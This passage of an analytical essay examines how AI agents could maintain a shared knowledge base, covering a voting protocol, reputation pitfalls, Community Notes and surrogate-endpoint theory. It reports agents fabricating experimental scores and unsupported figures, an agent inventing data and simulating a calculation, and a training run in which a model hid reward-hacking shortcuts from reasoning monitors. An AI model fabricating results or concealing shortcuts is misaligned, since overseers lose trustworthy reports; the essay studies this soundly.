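The protocol accepted nearly all the good entries, with recall of 0.994 and 0.973. About one active entry in six still fell short of the standard under moderate adversity, and one in five under heavy adversity. Many of these were probably mediocre rather than false, but Johnson accepts that this failure rate may be too high for a store that people rely on.

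He emphasises that the protocol's precision fell by only 1.9 points under heavy adversity, while majority voting's fell by 5.1. But the proposals themselves seem to have been worse. When everything is accepted, precision is the share of proposals that are good, and this fell from 51 to 43 per cent, even though the paper describes half the entries as good in every run. If the other sets of rules faced the same proposals, acceptance by majority vote multiplied the odds that an entry was good by about 3.7 under moderate adversity and 3.8 under heavy adversity. Acceptance by the full protocol multiplied them by about 4.6 and 5.5. So the majority was no worse at telling good entries from bad ones under heavy adversity, which is odd because far fewer voters were honest.

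Hiding the votes added 8.2 points of precision under moderate adversity and 8.6 under heavy adversity, while reputation weights added 3.2 and 6.9. Discussion made no significant difference, even though the simulation assumed that agents that took part would judge entries more accurately. The simulation included no actual arguments, so we can't tell from it whether discussion among real agents would help.

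The paper reports that penalties never came into play in any run and that removing them changed nothing. The first claim contradicts its finding that 3.3 per cent of honest and broken agents received serious penalties under moderate adversity.

The simulation also left out acceptance by silence and decisions by arbiters, and put every entry to a vote. The precision of 0.826 therefore describes entries decided by vote, a step Johnson expects most real entries to skip.

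### Agents that already know the answer

The simulated honest agents vote according to an entry's true quality, but a real agent reviewing the entry about the save command has only the manual, what its language model has learned, and any tests it decides to run. The simulation measures how well the rules combine knowledge that some voters already have. It can't measure how often real agents would have that knowledge, and none of the seven types is an honest agent that works properly but is still mistaken.

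Real AI reviewers miss many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so combining different systems helps a lot. The other seven were all deletions, which are hard to notice when the remaining text reads well. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors simply by flagging more passages as wrong.

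People who check claims make mistakes too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human agreed on 86 per cent. A third check settled the disagreements and found errors by both the agent and the human.

### How a shared mistake earns a good reputation

Reputation is meant to shift influence towards reviewers who judge well, but the program measures good judgement by how often they agree with the final decision. This can go wrong, as in a simplified example with seven honest agents whose votes count in proportion to their reputation. Five of them learned about the program from the outdated manual, while the other two run the command before they vote.

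All seven agents start with a reputation of 0.5. When they vote on a false entry taken from the manual, the five mistaken agents vote for it and the two that ran the test vote against it, so the total is 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The simulation accepts any entry that reaches 0.6, so this one gets in. The mistaken agents' reputation then rises to 2/3, and the testers' falls to 1/3. After ten such votes, the mistaken agents have 11/12 (about 0.92) and the testers have 1/12 (about 0.08).

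Now suppose only three agents, both testers and one of the mistaken five, review the next false entry. The testers vote against it, so a simple majority would reject it, but the weighted total is 11/12 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 0.75, and the entry is accepted. The reputation system makes the group less accurate here than a simple majority vote would, because it has reduced the weight of the only agents that checked.

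The full protocol might not help them. It combines this score with a second one, based on how reviewers rate each other, but the second score also depends on how often the reviewers have agreed. Agents with poor reputations can lose the right to review, and filing a dispute requires an even better reputation than reviewing does.

If somebody gets the entry retracted, the simulation takes a lot of reputation away from every agent that approved it. This could correct the problem if the new panel sees the mistake. If the panel's agents also learned from the manual, they will uphold the entry, the agent that disputed it will lose reputation, and the agent that wrote it will earn a bonus for surviving the challenge. The outcome would be quite different if the program also scored agents on some entries that somebody had tested.

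Johnson acknowledges part of this problem. He calls his argument that honest agents will gain the best reputations circular, because it assumes that they already hold most of the voting weight. He claims only that the system will preserve an honest majority where there is one. Even an honest majority would not solve the problem in the example, where all seven agents are already honest.

He concedes that, besides producing hallucinations that his rules cannot detect, agents can bias the results on purpose without breaking any rule. An agent might vote only when its side is likely to win. Several agents could do this together, and each would still have a clean record.

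### Replaying Community Notes

Johnson also tested the protocol on real votes, cast by people rather than AI agents. The votes came from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users can attach a note to a misleading post and other users rate whether the note is helpful. Johnson applied his rules to 202,315 ratings of 1,670 notes and compared the results with the programme's own decisions. The protocol agreed with 98.9 per cent of those decisions, and a simple majority vote agreed with 99.1 per cent.

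The replay measured agreement between different ways of counting the same ratings. If most raters believed a false note, Community Notes, the majority vote and Johnson's protocol could all approve it, and the replay would count that as a success. The sample also included only notes that Community Notes had classified as helpful or not helpful, so it left out those on which raters had not reached a verdict.

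On the 198 notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol agreed with 99.5 per cent of the decisions and the majority vote with 98.0, a difference of only three notes. On the 222 notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol did worse, agreeing with 95.0 per cent against the majority vote's 98.2. Hiding the votes made no difference, which Johnson expected because Community Notes raters cannot easily see each other's ratings.

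### Memories that real agents keep

Johnson leaves tests with real language models to future work, so the only evidence on his protocol comes from the simulation and the replay. Other researchers have studied real agents that keep memories, write wikis and publish papers. None of these systems used Johnson's rules, but the studies show what kinds of errors the knowledge stores agents build contain and which checks find them.

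*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies how false facts get into an agent's memory. Existing methods often keep facts that are relevant, new and likely to be useful. These criteria cannot distinguish "Alice graduated in 2012" from "Alice graduated in 2015". Zhang and Li's method uses a language model to rate five times how strongly the available text supports a fact, and stores the fact only if the average score is at least 0.7 out of 1.

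They tested this on facts from real conversations, half of which they had altered to make them false:

| Test | False facts among those stored | True facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations, everything stored | 50% | 100% |
| Long conversations, with the check | 34% | 58% |
| Shorter conversations, everything stored | 50% | 100% |
| Shorter conversations, with the check | 37% | 93% |

Rejecting facts at random left the false share at 48 and 49 per cent, so the check clearly did better than chance. But the test favoured the method, because the researchers had already put the true version of every fact into the memory for it to find. When they gave it short, unambiguous texts instead, only 1.2 per cent of the stored facts were false and it kept all the true ones. This kind of source check seems to work well when the source is clear, but rather badly when the evidence is somewhere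 in hundreds of lines of chat. The researchers deliberately made half the facts false, so the results don't measure how many errors an ordinary memory contains.

A memory can also pass on bad habits. *Memory Contagion* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that prefers long answers. Agents store the answers it liked, and later agents that read them also write long answers, even if their own evaluators have no such preference. This kind of effect was detectable when only 20 per cent of the stored memories were biased, but it did not appear in every system.

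Better records can help with some of these problems. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that tracks where each entry came from and which version is current. Agents can then avoid versions that have been replaced, but the newer version may be the wrong one.

### Wikis that agents write

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns documents into a wiki of linked pages. The system records the mistakes it finds in an "Error Book", works out their causes, and adds instructions to prevent them from recurring. Ordinary programs look for faults in form, such as links to missing pages. A language model looks for faults in content by comparing pages with their sources and checking some of the pages for contradictions with each other.

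In the four wikis that the researchers built, between 80 and 92 per cent of the errors found were faults in form, such as broken links. The rest were unsupported facts and contradictions. Errors of content may have been more common than these figures suggest, because a program can test every link, but the search for contradictions covered only a sample. Without the Error Book, the agents that used the wiki scored 3.4 to 4.0 points lower out of 100 on questions about the documents. The experiment removed repairs of form and content together, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from broken links and how much from false statements.

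LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that a model wrote from memory, gives a better idea of accuracy, though no community of agents reviewed it. Besides the articles they compared with Grokipedia's, Saeed and Razniewski had models write about 1.3 million articles on whatever subjects came up. Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the main model's claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers, well below the 86 per cent in the Grokipedia comparison, and contradicted 1.2 per cent. The other 30.5 per cent may be true or false. On subjects that Wikipedia lacks, selected websites supported 57.6 per cent of the claims, so the articles are hardest to confirm where readers have the fewest other sources. Saeed and Razniewski warn that nobody has audited most of the articles.

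### Archives of papers by agents

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) gave teams of AI agents an archive where they could publish papers and read each other's. The agents looked for better ways of prompting a language model to solve 500 maths problems, of which it initially solved 70.2 per cent. A team that could read its own earlier papers raised this to 78.2 per cent after 40 papers, while one that could not levelled off at about 73.8 per cent. Three teams that shared an archive reached 79.8 per cent.

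The shared archive therefore helped, even though some of the papers contained false results. When code failed, a repair tool sometimes deleted the central part of the method, or the agents' code printed realistic scores without running an experiment. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the system made this worse by scoring drafts against NeurIPS conference standards and keeping the best, which probably favoured papers that claimed better results. They had to check the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figure. So the evidence that the archive worked comes from problems with known answers and from people who checked what the programs had done.

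Another archive, *ClawXiv* (2026), accepts papers that people write with AI. It checks that the files are complete, the document compiles and the signatures are valid, and does a basic check for unsafe content. It openly leaves scientific quality to authors and readers, which at least avoids suggesting that an accepted paper is correct.

False results are still common in papers by newer agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 open research problems. A language model then audited the 135 papers for integrity, for example by checking whether the reported numbers matched the agents' own files. Only 21 passed, and one OpenAI agent wrote 11 of those. The auditor was also an OpenAI model, but when the researchers had an Anthropic model re-audit 30 of the papers, it ranked the companies' agents in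 the same order. It passed twice as many of those papers as the first auditor had, so the pass rate depends heavily on the auditor.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. They resemble the Wikipedia footnotes that cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95 per cent of them.

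The researchers wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92 per cent) to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too. As an admission rule, it would give high precision and low recall. It also cannot measure how good the experiment was.

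A paper can report its numbers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed two papers by agents on questions the researchers had studied themselves, and rejected both. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

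### What agents posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a site like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Johnson cites a study of it as confirmation that quality quickly collapses when agents produce knowledge together without governance. Judging by the published figures, it is a fairly unpromising place to look for knowledge. For *Agents in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Mei and colleagues collected 137,485 posts by 27,269 agents over nine days. They classed 88.8 per cent of the comments as shallow, and found that posts attempting an attack drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 kinds of malicious activity and two spam campaigns. According to a study cited in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), 27 per cent of 44,000 posts were harmful.

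But a shallow comment can be true, and these figures don't measure what share of the agents' factual claims were false. Moltbook was also a place to talk, and nobody had asked the agents to build a reference work. The agents did judge posts collectively, by voting for the ones they liked. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. If a knowledge base used votes like these to measure reputation, a few popular agents could end up with most of the influence, whether or not they were right.

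It is also unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

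## When is good conduct a reliable sign of accuracy?

Votes on Moltbook mostly measured popularity, but other records of behaviour can help show what is true. One program identified many Wikipedia hoaxes from the way their creators behaved. Another could often detect that a majority was wrong from the way a dissenting model argued. In both cases, researchers had first compared the behaviour with answers they already knew.

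Medical researchers have a well-developed theory of this problem. They often cannot wait years to see whether a drug prevents deaths, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Researchers eventually compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. The groups were nearly equal in size, but 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo.

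### A proxy that improves while the outcome gets worse

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a good surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate, we should learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient received:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For a knowledge base, the treatment is a conduct rule, the surrogate is good conduct and the outcome is truth. Let g be the share of entries that come with good conduct, a the share of those that are true, and b the share of the other entries that are true. Then:

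share of all entries that are true = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Prentice's criterion holds only if a and b are the same with and without the rule. If so, and if a is larger than b, any rule that raises g must make the store more accurate. But a rule can change a and b.

Suppose a knowledge base receives 600 routine entries and 400 difficult ones each month. Some contributors quote the relevant passage from their source, which helps because they have to reread it. Quoting raises the share of entries that are true from 98 to 99 per cent for routine entries and from 50 to 90 per cent for difficult ones. The people in charge then rank contributors by how many of their entries include a quotation. Contributors add quotations to routine entries, which takes a minute each, and have less time for the difficult ones.

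| Entries | Before: number | Before: true | After: number | After: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with quotation | 100 | 99 | 500 | 495 |
| Routine, without | 500 | 490 | 100 | 98 |
| Difficult, with quotation | 300 | 270 | 200 | 180 |
| Difficult, without | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 909 | 1,000 | 873 |

The ranking increased the number of entries with a quotation from 400 to 700, but the number of true entries fell from 909 to 873. Encouraging quotation in this way did harm, even though quoting made both kinds of entry more accurate. Entries with a quotation were also more often true than the rest, both before the ranking (92 per cent against 90) and after it (96 against 66).

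A treatment can improve a surrogate, and the surrogate can improve the outcome, yet the treatment can make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that several standard definitions of a good surrogate do not rule it out. Even Prentice's criterion does not rule it out if contributors tend to behave best on the entries most likely to be wrong.

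Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, trace the paradox to an unrecorded factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, which in the example is the difficulty of an entry. If no such factor existed, we could multiply the two effects to predict the change in accuracy. The ranking raised quoting by 30 percentage points, and quoting raises the share of true entries by 16.6 points on average, so we would expect accuracy to rise by about 5 points (0.30 × 16.6), but it fell by 3.6 points.

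Yin and colleagues also calculate how strong the surrogate's effect must be to rule out the paradox when we know the outcomes before the change but only the surrogate after it. In the example, quoting would have to raise the share of true entries by more than 67 percentage points, which is impossible because 540 of the 1,000 entries were already true without a quotation. So someone would have to check entries written after the change to be sure that it had helped.

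*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three requirements, taken from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. Applied to a conduct rule, they are:

- with or without the rule, entries with good conduct are at least as likely to be true as the others;
- the rule does not make good conduct rarer;
- among entries with the same conduct, those written under the rule are at least as likely to be true as those written without it.

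These requirements are enough because, in the formula above, the total cannot fall if neither a nor b falls and entries move only from the less accurate group to the more accurate one. In the example, the ranking broke the last requirement, since the share of unquoted entries that were true fell from 90 to 66 per cent.

### Four conditions

Conduct records alone can never confirm that last requirement, but we can say what makes it more likely to hold. Good conduct is a fairly reliable sign of accuracy when:

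1. somebody has tested the rule against outcomes, in the use people now make of it;
2. the contributors are competent and their errors are largely independent;
3. following the rule is costly for anyone who has not done the real work;
4. nobody is optimising for the appearance of compliance.

A test against outcomes measures how much more often good conduct accompanies true claims than false ones. In Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds that a claim is true. The other conditions are reasons to expect the ratio to stay high after the test ends.

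### Rules that somebody has tested

Forecasting tournaments allow an unusually clean test because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues report on four years of tournaments run for American intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened before. Trained forecasters' Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained forecasters. Advice about how to think therefore produced a modest gain in accuracy.

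Hospital ratings are a less successful example. Since the early 2000s, the American health programme Medicare has published how often hospitals follow recommended steps, such as giving aspirin to heart-attack patients. These measures seem to pass the test, because trials had shown that many of the treatments save lives. But the trials compared patients who received a treatment with patients who did not, whereas Medicare used the measures to compare hospitals.

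Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow examined 3,657 hospitals in 2006, comparing those at the 25th percentile of the ranking with those at the 75th. For heart attacks, the better-scoring hospitals had death rates 0.5 percentage points lower during the stay and 1.2 points lower after a year. For heart failure, the difference was at most 0.2 points. In the same year, Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues found that the heart-attack measures together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in 30-day death rates between hospitals.

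None of this is a reason to doubt that aspirin helps patients. If nearly every hospital gives it, the few that don't will hardly affect the comparison, and much of what keeps patients alive isn't on any checklist. Similarly, a rule about footnotes might help each contributor who follows it and still be nearly useless for deciding which of two contributors to believe.

### Raters who make different mistakes

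X's Community Notes programme relies on contributors making different errors. It generally shows a note to everyone only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. A note containing a mistake that appeals to only one political side will therefore usually not be shown, but one containing a mistake that both sides make still can be.

Matthew Allen and colleagues checked whether the notes were accurate, which was not part of Johnson's replay. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, they assessed 205 publicly shown notes about covid vaccines and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. About half cited highly credible sources, and 7 per cent cited sources of low credibility.

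This is strong evidence that readers could trust these notes, but weaker evidence that the voting made them trustworthy. The study did not assess a comparison group of rejected notes. If 97 per cent of those were accurate too, the voting did almost nothing to improve accuracy. The figure may also not apply to breaking news, because volunteers can easily find good sources on vaccines.

Later audits found that the programme withholds many notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which users had written notes. For 209 of them, or 74 per cent, X had not shown an accurate note to all users. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported that more than 90 per cent of about 1.7 million notes had never reached the public. Many of those notes may have been wrong or unnecessary,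 so the figure does not measure recall. But requiring opponents to agree keeps out many good notes along with the bad ones, especially on the subjects where people disagree most.

### Work that is hard to fake

Following a conduct rule is a stronger sign of accuracy when a contributor without evidence for the claim would find the rule hard to follow. One example is *Registered Reports*, a format in which researchers send a journal their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

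Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, 30 of them true. With a fixed plan, they detect 80 per cent of the true effects and get a false positive for 5 per cent of the false hypotheses. That makes 24 correct positive results and 3.5 wrong ones, so 87 per cent are correct. Now suppose they decide after seeing the data when to stop collecting, which measure to report and which comparison to make. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed in 2011 that combining four such freedoms can raise the false-positive rate from 5 to 61 per cent. Even if these freedoms also helped the researchers detect every true effect, they would have 30 correct positive results and about 43 wrong ones, so only 41 per cent would be correct.

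In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers who choose this format may test riskier ideas, and many of the reports repeated earlier studies that people already doubted. But only half of the reports that tested something new found support. Ordinary psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96 per cent of the time, so their literature is probably missing many failures, and some of its successes are probably false.

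Scheel and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, since a negative result can also be wrong. Repeating experiments tests accuracy more directly. According to *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?*, a group of 270 researchers tried to replicate 100 psychology studies in 2015 and succeeded with only a third. Reformers hoped that better research practices would raise that rate.

### A paper about rigour

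In November 2023 a paper by John Protzko and 16 co-authors seemed to show that rigorous methods make findings more replicable. Four laboratories had spent about six years discovering and repeating 16 new findings, using large samples, *preregistration* (recording hypotheses and analyses in advance) and open methods. The abstract, reproduced in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), reports that 86 per cent of the replication attempts succeeded, compared with an average of about 50 per cent in earlier projects. When one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect was 97 per cent as large as the original. The paper concluded that this "justifies confidence in rigour-enhancing methods". UC Santa Barbara, one of the universities involved, called the result "an existence proof".

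The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. In the *Retraction Note* (2024) on the paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, the editors gave four reasons:

- the paper lacked transparency about the hypotheses and predictions that the overall study was meant to test, and misstated them;
- the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had;
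- they had selected outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data;
- they had reported data and analyses incompletely.

All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the editors' other concerns. They wrote, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors" (Hill, 2024, *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*). The editors invited a new manuscript, and the authors said they would submit one.

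Bak-Coleman and Devezer, the critics who prompted the inquiry, pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the researchers had originally set out to study whether merely investigating an effect scientifically could make it shrink, not whether effects were replicable. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) describes the critics' further objection that the study could not show that the rigorous practices caused the high replication rate. All four laboratories used the practices, so there was no comparison group without them. The laboratories might also have chosen effects that were easy to repeat.

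The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the inquiry in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). She found that "original discoveries" sometimes meant effects from the pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies, so it was unclear what the 86 per cent should be compared with. According to the paper, the pilots were preregistered too, but she could find only a handful of the records.

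A preregistration is difficult to fake if somebody opens it and compares it with the paper, but anyone can type the word "preregistered". According to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), the critics asked before the inquiry which document contained the plan for the main analyses, and after a week the authors could not yet say. The post suggests that many readers and reviewers accept a signal of rigour even when the evidence is missing, and that the authors' reputations may have helped. One of them, Brian Nosek, runs the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. Another, Leif Nelson, had helped to show how much harm flexible analysis can do.

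The retraction does not mean that the 16 findings are false or that the practices are useless. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, wrote that such tools can improve good science but "don't turn bad science into good science". The critics could find the problem because the project's files were open, so one of the practices the paper recommended did work.

In clinical research too, replicability is easier to measure than to explain. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a higher rate than earlier studies had, but did not establish whether practices common in clinical trials, such as random assignment and registering plans in advance, were the reason.

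### When people work towards the score

Even a rule that takes effort to follow can stop being a reliable sign of accuracy once somebody rewards compliance. Medicare measured how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arriving at hospital. Manreet Kanwar and colleagues compared 518 patients admitted with suspected pneumonia before and after this limit took effect. The share who received antibiotics in time rose from 54 to 66 per cent, while the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 per cent. The hospital's score could improve while its diagnoses got worse without anyone cheating, because doctors who waited for a clear X-ray risked missing the deadline. More patients therefore seem to have received the diagnosis and the drugs before anyone could be sure.

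Google described a similar effect in a language model in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

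- terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning;
- features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A developer who searched only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. The run was not part of training any released model, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

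Before the penalty, the model's reasoning was a fairly good guide to its shortcuts, because almost nine in ten of them appeared there. This was mainly because nothing in training had rewarded the model for hiding anything in its reasoning. A knowledge base that starts grading agents on how careful their explanations sound could lose the same kind of evidence.

For the same reason, it matters how researchers measure improvement. Cawley (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This is good news if the testers examined what the models did, but much less informative if they relied on the models' own accounts.

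### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should examine an agent's conduct as well as count its right answers. An AI agent can get the right answer from a picture's caption without looking at the picture, from a paper's abstract without reading the paper, or by making two mistakes that cancel out. It can also pretend to have run a program. Each of these will eventually produce a wrong answer, perhaps in a hospital or a law firm, and anyone who looked only at the earlier right answers would have had no warning.

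Gritta and colleagues therefore wrote checklists of the steps an agent should take, and had a language model read the agent's full record and tick them off. One task asked how many points Formula One drivers over 28 had scored in a certain race. The results from three agents show how far apart process and outcome can be:

| Agent's model | Checklist score, out of 100 | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
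| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 25 | No |

GPT-4.1 lost marks because it added up the points itself when the checklist required a program. GPT-4.1-mini followed nearly every step but made a reasoning error. The o3-mini agent never looked up the race calendar, invented the wrong race, and simulated the calculation.

Across all 20 tasks in the study, process and accuracy were only loosely related. On 15 tasks from a public benchmark, o3-mini scored 44 for process and got 40 per cent of the answers right, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 70 but got one fewer right (33 per cent). Answers to some of the benchmark tasks had leaked onto the internet, so an agent could get those tasks right by searching for the answer instead of doing the work. On five new tasks, o3-mini was the worst on both measures. The study has too few tasks to show that agents with higher checklist scores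 will be more accurate in future, which the argument depends on. The checklist is a proxy, and somebody would have to test it against outcomes.

The argument for judging an agent by its conduct is strongest when few of its answers have been checked. An agent that guesses on yes-or-no questions has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least six out of ten right, so ten checked answers will barely distinguish it from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. With 200 questions, the guesser's chance of reaching 60 per cent falls to about 0.3 per cent. Someone who has only ten checked answers and a full record of how the agent found them should read the record.

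Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues directly compared the two ways of judging people in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). Earlier laboratory research had suggested that people who must answer for outcomes tend to make worse judgments, for example because they defend decisions they have already made. Chang and his colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for ten months. One group answered for their reasoning, another for their accuracy, another for both, and the last for neither.

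All the groups held accountable did better than the group that was not. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on reasoning, and their lead grew over time. Forecasters who keep finding out how they did can drop good advice when it stops working, which those required to follow it cannot do. But forecasters judged on reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, and people who read their explanations made better forecasts. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge more usefully than those judged only on accuracy.

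In a shared knowledge base, a true entry is equally useful to readers however its author arrived at it, so tests of individual entries should look at the facts. How an agent works matters more when we have to decide whether to trust its next entry. The evidence from the tournaments favours keeping both kinds of record, with rules of reasoning that somebody has already compared with results. The cases meet the four conditions to very different degrees:

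| Case | Tested against outcomes | Competent contributors, different errors | Costly without real work | No reward for appearance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting training | Yes | Partly | Not needed, since forecasts were scored | Yes | Error fell by 6 to 11% |
| Registered Reports | Partly | Unknown | Largely | Largely | 44% positive results, against 96% |
| Community Notes on vaccines | Yes, in one sample | Largely | Partly | Partly | 97.5% of shown notes accurate |
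| Hospital measures | For treatments, not for ranking hospitals | Unknown | Partly | No | Explained 6% of variation in heart-attack deaths |
| Protzko and colleagues' preregistration | No | Unknown | No, because reviewers accepted the label | Disputed | Retracted |
| Penalty on a model's reasoning | No | Not applicable | No | No | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Checklists for AI agents | On 20 tasks | Mixed | Partly | Yes | Highest score on one task went with a wrong answer |

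## How much checking is needed, and where does checking fail?

Testing entries against the facts takes a lot of work, and few knowledge bases have the resources to test every entry. The number of tests needed depends largely on how often contributors build on existing entries, because building on an error creates more errors.

Suppose contributors keep adding claims to a store and nobody removes any. A share e of the new claims are false in themselves, perhaps because somebody misread a source or a language model hallucinated. With probability k, a new claim also inherits the truth or falsity of a randomly chosen stored claim. For example, a guide to backing up files will be wrong if it relies on a wrong entry about the save command. Let f be the share of stored claims that are false.

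A new claim is true only if it has no error of its own (probability 1 − e) and inherits none (probability 1 − kf). So:

share of new claims that are false = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − kf) = e + (1 − e)kf

If this share is above f, new claims push f up, and if it is below f, they pull it down. In the long run f settles where the two are equal:

f = e + (1 − e)kf, which gives f = e / (1 − (1 − e)k)

With e = 5 per cent and k = 0.8, f is 0.05/0.24, or about 21 per cent. Contributors who introduce an error one time in twenty end up with a store in which about one claim in five is false. If nobody built on stored claims (k = 0), the share would stay at 5 per cent. If every claim built on a stored claim (k = 1), the whole store would eventually be false, however small e was.

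This partly supports the prediction in *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* that hallucination debt builds up without outside verification. In the model, the false share rises well above e, but it rises slowly and levels off unless k is 1. A store that starts with 1,000 true claims would be about 9 per cent false at 10,000 claims and 17 per cent at a million. AI agents might write that much sooner than human editors, who might need decades.

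The values of e and k are only illustrations, and the other assumptions are debatable. Readers sometimes notice errors by chance and fix them, and a conclusion drawn from a false claim can be true by luck. Both would lower f. But people may repeat striking falsehoods more often than dull truths, which would raise f.

### What a check at entry is worth

Now suppose that a check stops half of all false claims before they enter the store and lets in every true one. Someone could achieve this by testing a random half of the proposals with a test that is never wrong. If q is the false share of the proposals, a share q/2 gets in and the check removes the other q/2, so:

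f = (q/2) / (1 − q/2), where q = 0.05 + 0.76f

Combining the two gives 0.38f² − 0.595f + 0.025 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is f = 0.043. A check that misses half of the false claims therefore cuts the long-run false share from 21 per cent to about 4 per cent. The reduction is this large because the check applies at every generation, stopping half of the original errors, then half of the claims that inherit the errors it missed, and so on.

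A source check stops fewer false claims if the cited source is another entry in the store. Suppose the check stops half of the claims that introduce their own error, but passes every claim that faithfully follows a false entry. Then f = (0.025 + 0.76f)/0.975, which gives f of about 12 per cent.

| Check at entry | Long-run false share |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Source check against the store, stops half of fresh errors | 12% |
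| Test against the facts, one proposal in five | 11% |
| Test against the facts, every second proposal | 4% |
| Test against the facts, nine proposals in ten | 0.6% |

In this example, testing one proposal in five against the facts helps slightly more than a source check that catches half of the new errors.

### The Brazilian aardvark

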